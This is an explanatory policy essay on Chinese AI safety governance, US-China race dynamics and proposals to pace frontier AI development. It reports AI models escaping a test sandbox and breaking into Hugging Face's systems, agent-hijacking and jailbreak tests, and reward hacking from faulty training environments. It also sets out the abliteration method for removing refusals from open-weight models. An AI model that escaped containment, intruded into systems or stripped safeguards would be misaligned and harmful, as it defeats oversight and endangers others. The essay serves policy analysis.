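China's official guidance has covered loss of control of AI since September 2024, when the first AI Safety Governance Framework was published under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control" (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)).

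National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that this might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. It has a new appendix on managing the risks of agents. In a single sentence, it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and gives development and safety equal weight.

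The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it in a broadcast interview as a yardstick regulators can measure companies against. That gives it more force than a think-tank paper, particularly because companies in China depend on official goodwill. Outsiders cannot tell how often regulators use it this way.

Guidelines from May 2026 are more specific about agents. They call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and to leave the final decision with the user. They list both "operational loss of control" and tampering with training data as security risks.

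Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined American and European developers in promising to set limits on the risks it would accept and to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below those limits. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and study frontier risks. But METR counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. Although American developers have weakened their promises, most Chinese developers never made any in comparable detail.

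China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins to a group of prominent AI scholars and policy advisers.

More binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, from data and training to use. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could try new products under lighter rules (凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026)). Life-cycle standards could close the gap for internal models if they applied before release. Wang gave no date for a law and no threshold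 at which a developer would have to stop.

| Measure | Status | Political content | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2023 | Binding | A main concern | Hardly covered |
| Basic security requirements, 2024 | Used in registration | Tests with pass marks | General advice |
| Company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Not the focus | Promises of testing and research |
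| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Official guidance | Not the focus | Detection, blocking and human decisions |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Official guidance | One risk among many | Covered, including self-improvement |
| Legislative plan, November 2026 | Announced | Not specified | Life-cycle standards, still to be written |

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

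The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and military accidents. It attracted attention because it appeared in Qiushi, which the Party's Central Committee publishes and which carries Xi Jinping's speeches and guidance for officials on how to interpret policy. Qiushi's editors have to consider whether the leadership would object to talk of extinction, while academics can speculate about it without consequence. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

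The sentence was probably deliberate. Qiushi's website reprinted it on 27 November, and Xi had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In late July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the same website that a growing number of people consider loss of control a real risk.

Still, the essay announces no law, budget or limit on training, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. It calls for red lines but doesn't say where they should be. Its remedies include better tools for detecting risks, computing support for poorer countries, and room for companies to experiment. It recommends that countries build trust through less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, which would leave the danger to human survival until later.

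It also does not suggest slowing down. Zhong had rejected that more directly, writing that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI but to improve governance along the way. Zhong also blamed the Hugging Face incident on America's market-led approach. Beijing can therefore use warnings about AI to criticize the United States, which is a reason for some caution about how far those warnings will restrain Chinese developers.

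### How well the safeguards work

CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 give the most detailed public picture of a Chinese model's safeguards. The results depended heavily on how the testers worded their requests.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which ask for working attacks on a browser component without stating a criminal purpose.

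GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results measure how permissive the model is, not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service. Z.ai's customers may therefore see more refusals than CAISI did. However, CAISI's set-up is more relevant for a model that anyone can download.

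GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of four harmful tasks and three hiding places, and none worked. It then used software to search for new attacks for one of those tasks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models.

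This pattern fits the explanation that customers drive safety spending, since hijacking hurts Z.ai's own customers while biological misuse mostly hurts other people. But evidence from one model isn't enough to prove it.

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated environment that UK AISI was using to test it. Some American models have done the same.

Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This was unusual for a company competing on coding. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of points it missed. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and the released model was still much better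 at hacking than the previous one.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) noted that the announcement came as fears of AI-powered attacks were growing. Moonshot reported the figures itself, and it may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or regulators. But it accepted a lower score on the same test, or a similar one, that its rival Z.ai had been using for publicity only two months earlier. This is a small piece of evidence that competition does not always reduce safety.

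### Why downloaded safeguards come off

After release, the developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers on its own servers, ban suspicious customers and fix weaknesses quickly. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model runs it without these controls. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and the user can change those too.

One way to stop a model from refusing harmful requests is to train it further on examples of such requests paired with helpful answers. This takes far less computing power than the original training.

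Another method, called abliteration, needs hardly any training. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave a direction, r, that largely determined whether the model refused. If r has length 1, a user can remove it from any list h:

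h′ = h − (r·h) r

In an invented example with two numbers, let h = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1). Then r·h is 4, and subtracting 4r from h gives h′ = (3, 0). This removes the part that signals "refuse" and leaves the rest unchanged. The user can build the same subtraction permanently into the weights, and the model keeps nearly all its other abilities.

Moonshot's approach is more durable, because no edit can unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. A determined user could add the material back with further training, but would need the data, some expertise and enough chips to train a model of nearly three trillion parameters. That would stop most amateurs but be much less of an obstacle to a government. The removal was also only partial, and a model that scores 81% still has plenty of hacking ability that people could misuse.

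China's latest framework sets firm limits on how people may download and use open models, according to the broadcaster that interviewed Wen. Chinese regulators can enforce these limits at home but have little power over users in other countries, and no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

All of this applies to open weights from any country. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from thirteen models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and France's Mistral also publishes weights, as Zhou Li (2026) noted in an industry survey. Chinese models currently cause more concern because they are the most capable ones anyone can download. If Amazon or Meta overtook Moonshot, the greatest risk from open weights would come from an American company.

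A lack of safeguards can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it found the more restricted American models less useful and turned to GLM-5.2.

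## Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The United States could probably slow its AI development by several weeks, and perhaps a few months, without losing its lead over China. It could not take the extra year or two that Anthropic's chief executive hopes for unless China slowed down too or the lead became much larger. How much a delay would hurt the United States depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, how many American companies wait, and whether a short lead matters much.

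### The argument against slowing down

The debate intensified on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis backed a coordinated slowdown the same day, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026).

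The argument against slowing down has three premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. China would then catch up with the United States or pass it.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of moving fast.

President Trump made a short version of this argument the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, also defended minimal regulation. On 14 September Trump phoned a technology conference and called the fears a hoax, according to 凤凰网. He also said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

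Trump softened his position after his party lost both houses of Congress. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Taken literally, this condition is much looser than the one he set in September, because a rule could erase most of the country's lead without leaving it far behind. He also offered to work with Democrats on guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

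Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some commentators, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, go further. Amodei accepts the third premise but not the conclusion. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead.

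### Anthropic's case for a larger lead

Anthropic's essay *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that a larger American lead would make AI safer. It said that when Chinese and American developers are close, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Tighter export controls and an end to distillation could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and more leverage to bring Beijing into safety agreements.

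The essay describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, China cannot match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly where most estimates put them in December 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already expressed the idea before the essay appeared, writing in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" (Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*). He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and "cash in" parts of it if alignment needed more work.

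One objection is that companies may never use the American lead to slow down for safety. In the good scenario in Anthropic's essay, the lead "is growing" in 2028. If companies were giving up some of it for safety, it would normally shrink, or at least grow more slowly, and the essay does not propose how much they should give up. American models have been ahead by an average of seven months since 2023. During that time OpenAI reportedly shortened its testing, and the leading American developers weakened their safety promises. A lead over China does little to reduce the pressure on a company whose closest competitor is also American. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are exceptions, but both came after models had broken into other organisations' systems.

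Export controls could also intensify the rivalry they are meant to help the United States win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China is not clearly racing towards superintelligence but may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that there is one. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make Beijing more cooperative, but a government that has just lost access to chips may be less willing to let foreigners check how it uses the chips it still has.

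Anthropic also stands to gain from the controls it recommends, which would weaken companies that undercut its prices. It filed for its stock-market listing 18 days after publishing the essay. Rendall and colleagues see a pattern from earlier arms races, in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in tough policies exaggerated foreign threats. But Nvidia profits from the opposite policy, so commercial interest alone does not show which side is right. Some of Anthropic's evidence also comes from outside the company, such as CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

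### How much of the lead a delay would cost

China's published plans prioritize using AI across the economy, so the first premise is uncertain. However, several Chinese companies want to build AGI. The calculations below assume the worst case for the United States, in which no Chinese developer chooses to slow down.

Anthropic's delay was at least six weeks, or 42 days. Raschka put the best Chinese model 93 days behind in early December. If every leading American developer stood still for 42 days while China carried on as before, the United States would lose

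42 / 93 ≈ 45%

of its lead, leaving 51 days. The result changes a great deal under other assumptions.

| Who waits 42 days | Chinese lag beforehand | Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Lead lost | Share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading American developers | 93 days | None | 42 days | 45% |
| All leading American developers | 6 months | None | 42 days | 23% |
| All leading American developers | 8 months | None | 42 days | 17% |
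| All leading American developers | 93 days | Half | 21 days | 23% |
| All leading American developers | 93 days | All | 0 days | 0% |
| Only the leader, with another American company 30 days behind | 93 days | None | 30 days | 32% |
| Only the leader, with another American company level | 93 days | None | 0 days | 0% |

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in July that China was managing to stay "around 6–8 months behind". A six-week US halt would use up about a fifth of that lead. But Chow (2026) wrote the same month, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. If the lead were only four weeks, a six-week halt would put China in front.

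A slowdown would shorten the American lead less if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. If Moonshot needs 93 days to reproduce each new American model, a 42-day delay in the next one also delays Moonshot's copy by 42 days, and the lag stays at 93 days. If only half of Chinese progress depends on new American models, the same delay would shorten the lead by 21 days, half as much as if none of it did. The half is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the true share. McGuire said that distillation lets Chinese companies skip part of the training process but not all of it.

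A follower that imitates American models can catch up with the United States more easily than it can pass it. It can keep learning from models already on sale, so it may keep gaining for a while after the United States stops advancing. Once it draws level, it has nobody left to copy and must find the next improvement itself.

If only the leading American company pauses, the US lead over China shrinks at most to the lead held by the next American company. A delay by Anthropic could therefore set Anthropic back a lot while barely reducing the US lead. So competition with China is a poor reason for one American company to refuse a short delay, although fear of falling behind domestic rivals may still be a good one.

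Even 42 days is probably too high an estimate for Anthropic's delay, because the company postponed one large training run and continued its smaller-scale research. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 3% of a 93-day lead.

### Slowing down for longer

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If American developers stopped completely for a year, they would lose twelve months, nearly four times Raschka's 93 days and one and a half times an eight-month lead. If they instead worked at half speed for a year, they would lose about six months, or three-quarters of an eight-month lead. In Gan's model, halving research compute would lose them only about four months over the whole takeoff.

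Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could have over China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American developers resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Amodei rejects a pause, and the two disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A larger American lead could provide most of the time needed if alignment takes a year, but export controls cannot provide enough if it takes a decade.

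Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring America's lead over China in months misses its real advantage, which is compute. Parrack puts that advantage at nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one, and Epoch AI's figures imply about seven to one.

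A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate, and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, American developers would gain about 0.9 days on their Chinese counterparts each day, and could win back a 42-day loss in about 47 days. They could also match China's research speed with a fraction of their compute and use the rest for safety and for customers.

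The measured lag narrowed in early 2026, even though American companies already had far more compute, which weakens Parrack's argument. Either the extra compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying. Parrack expects the advantage to grow as AI does more of the research, which is plausible but untested.

China could also pool its chips. If one Chinese project used all of the country's compute, an American company with a quarter of US compute (a share assumed for illustration) would have only 2.25 times as much. By the same rough square-root relationship between compute and speed, the company would do research 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project.

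Compute also matters after the models are finished, so equal models would not make the two countries equally powerful. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, a ninefold advantage in total compute would leave the United States with 17 times as much as China to run AI for businesses and the armed forces, since (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. A sevenfold advantage would leave it with 13 times as much.

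Parrack adds that a steadier pace may delay progress less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. If they don't, China could steal the models, and the United States could lose the lead it had raced to build.

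### When a Chinese lead would be worse

The third premise compares two dangers. Let r be the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and q the amount by which it raises the chance of a Chinese lead. The delay is worthwhile if

r × harm of a catastrophe > q × harm of a Chinese lead

Suppose a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by five. The delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. These percentages are invented, and there is no public evidence from which to estimate them reliably.

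An AI that escapes human control could harm everyone, whichever country built it, so for this risk the developer's care matters more than its nationality. Anthropic can reasonably reply that Chinese developers publish less safety testing. Only three of thirteen leading ones had published any results as of 2025. But that favours an American lead only if American companies use the lead to be careful. If staying ahead means becoming as careless as their rivals, racing makes little sense.

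Delay does more harm if a short lead is decisive. Tan assumes that the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance and the second is left with almost nothing. Tan also discusses a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation. In it, two countries can both hold back, and neither gains by going ahead alone, if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas today each side expects the other to keep going.

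A lead of a few months probably would not decide the contest, but it could do serious damage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not replace factories, energy, allies or trained engineers. Anthropic says in its own essay that there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won, but warns that a government could start using a new hacking or targeting ability within weeks.

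### War and concentrated power

The three premises leave out some of the risks of racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes both war and loss of control more likely. Faster military automation leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that feels it is losing ground might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. AI capability is also harder to measure than numbers of missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and be willing to fight.

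A government might also attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. The attack could target data centres or grow out of a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes attacking either extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so deterrence might not hold if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

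This creates a problem for Anthropic's plan. The essay calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression", and it might deter ordinary aggression. But if Beijing believed the advantage would be permanent, its reason to act would be strongest just before the United States achieved it. A gradual, limited lead is probably less provocative than the growing one in Anthropic's good scenario.

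An American victory could also concentrate power at home. Anthropic warns that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. This reasoning applies to the United States as well as China. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower would-be dictators inside the United States, where one government or a few companies would control the same systems.

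## Attempts to agree on limits

In early December 2026, the only known limits on the pace of frontier AI development were those that companies had set for themselves. OpenAI had proposed limits for the whole industry but had not said where the first limit should be set. Six American companies had signed a White House accord that did not restrict pace, and the US and Chinese governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

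| Arrangement | What it limits | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | One training run, new releases and early use of new models in research | Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company can observe | Damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | Developers that join | Not specified | Not specified |
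| White House accord, September 2026 | Neither speed nor capability | Six American companies | Outside auditors and board committees | No penalty |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Training, release and early use in research | Frontier developers under US law | Government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government could block a model |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | The two governments | Nobody | No penalty announced |

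### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced three restrictions at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the wait is an experiment.

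Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both can be right, because the six-week delay applies to one training run, whereas dangerous capabilities depend on all of Anthropic's research.

While the run waits, Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas on small models and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. The run then starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which recovers most of the lost time. Losing 2.5 days out of 42 is like doing research at about 94% of normal speed for six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

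The 14-day wait would probably matter more if Anthropic kept it up, although it sounds smaller. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. New models increasingly help to build their successors, so a wait at each step also delays every later step. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five, although the uncertainty is large.

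Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that announcing a sham pause so publicly would give employees a reason to expose it.

The evaluators Anthropic admitted in October could settle the question, but they may not be able to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable worry for a company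 that wants the field to slow down, but the redactions leave the public without much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

### OpenAI's proposal: a limit on perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as a shared measure and called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

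Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage it has not seen, one token at a time, and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. The corresponding losses are 1.39 and 0.69. Lower is better on both scales, so a limit on capability sets a minimum allowed loss.

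OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict very large amounts of text, and he published OpenAI's figures even though they would help its competitors. The company measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. This means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

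Small differences on this scale can therefore matter a lot, and the loss of OpenAI's models is now falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. If the first limit were 0.05 below today's best model, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

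A limit based on perplexity would account for improvements in method, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

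### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three weaknesses in using loss as a limit.

The first problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported scores that Kaplan took from an Anthropic index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

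Loss is also easy to game. Kaplan argued that a developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. A company might, for example, leave some of its best code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The model would then predict code badly in the test, though the finished product would write it well.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for completing tasks can learn to get the reward in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and said that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Anthropic's point that developers held at a limit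 could spend the time finding better ways to train, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

Losses for different companies' models cannot currently be compared, because each company tests on its own code. A shared secret test would only partly solve this, because companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 30 units on the same passage, but one divides it into 30 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Measuring loss per character would remove this discrepancy, but the gaming problem is harder to fix.

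Anthropic would have to obey any such limit, so it is not a neutral critic. But Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is persuasive, because a limit that stops the weaker of two models first would be hard to defend. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The added measures are closer to the actual dangers, but they take more judgement to assess, so companies would have more to dispute.

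OpenAI's proposal would be incomplete even with a perfect measure, because Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had told employees about three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

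### What competition law lets rivals agree

Competition law makes an agreement between companies even harder. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly promised not to sell a better model for six months, their customers would lose the improvements that competition is supposed to give them. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed the limits, also credits competition with driving progress and giving people choice.

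A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers over a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. A pause in AI development differs from price-fixing, and a judge might be more lenient, but no company can be sure of that in advance. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

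Rivals have much more freedom to share safety research, report incidents to one another and develop common tests, provided they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and each may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did. Pachocki's version of the proposal is close to this last option, since each developer would adopt the common limits individually. The legal risk would remain, because courts can infer an agreement from companies' public signals and matching behaviour.

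The US government can reduce the antitrust risk to companies that agree on limits. The Justice Department can tell companies beforehand whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer does not stop private lawsuits. A law that sets the limit is safer, because a company that obeys it has not conspired with anyone. The European Union's rules are somewhat more flexible, as they allow some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers and go no further than necessary.

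### The White House accord and a possible law

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls and outside audits. The government took part, but the accord did not make these promises binding. Amodei sees the accord as support for placing evaluators inside companies, with access similar to that of employees.

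Signatories face no penalty for breaking their promises, though a company that falsely told customers or shareholders it was complying could be sued for deceiving them. The promises cover how carefully a company checks its work but don't limit how fast it develops AI. In Gan's model, safety requirements without a limit on speed leave the reasons for racing in place. A company could pass an audit of its own rules while racing as hard as before.

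Amodei's proposed law would go much further. It would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would also examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the government could block a model's training or release if the model's capabilities passed a threshold and its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined procedure so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

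Lifland supports most of this but doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Counting chips is easier than measuring risk, and a cap would slow companies down even if nobody could prove that a particular model was unsafe. Anthropic's objective of matching safeguards to capabilities is more precise in principle, but in practice it allows a company to keep going whenever its own experts can persuade the regulator.

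The measurements needed to enforce a compute cap have begun to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. Regular, audited figures from several companies would show whether that change had happened.

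An American law would not bind Chinese developers who stay out of the American market. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would address this with tighter chip controls and supports three bills known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei's wider plan also calls for talks with China. The two policies conflict to some extent, because the United States would be asking for China's trust while trying to limit its computing power.

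### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise is important, but it includes no inspections and requires little change from either side, since neither was planning to hand those decisions to AI.

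During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. In his essay, Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents and welcomes the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. By early December, the two countries had announced no joint limit on training or release.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help engineers stop the models. But the Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the explanation without being able to check it through the hotline.

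Such channels have sometimes come before real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, a nine-year gap that would be very long by the standards of AI.

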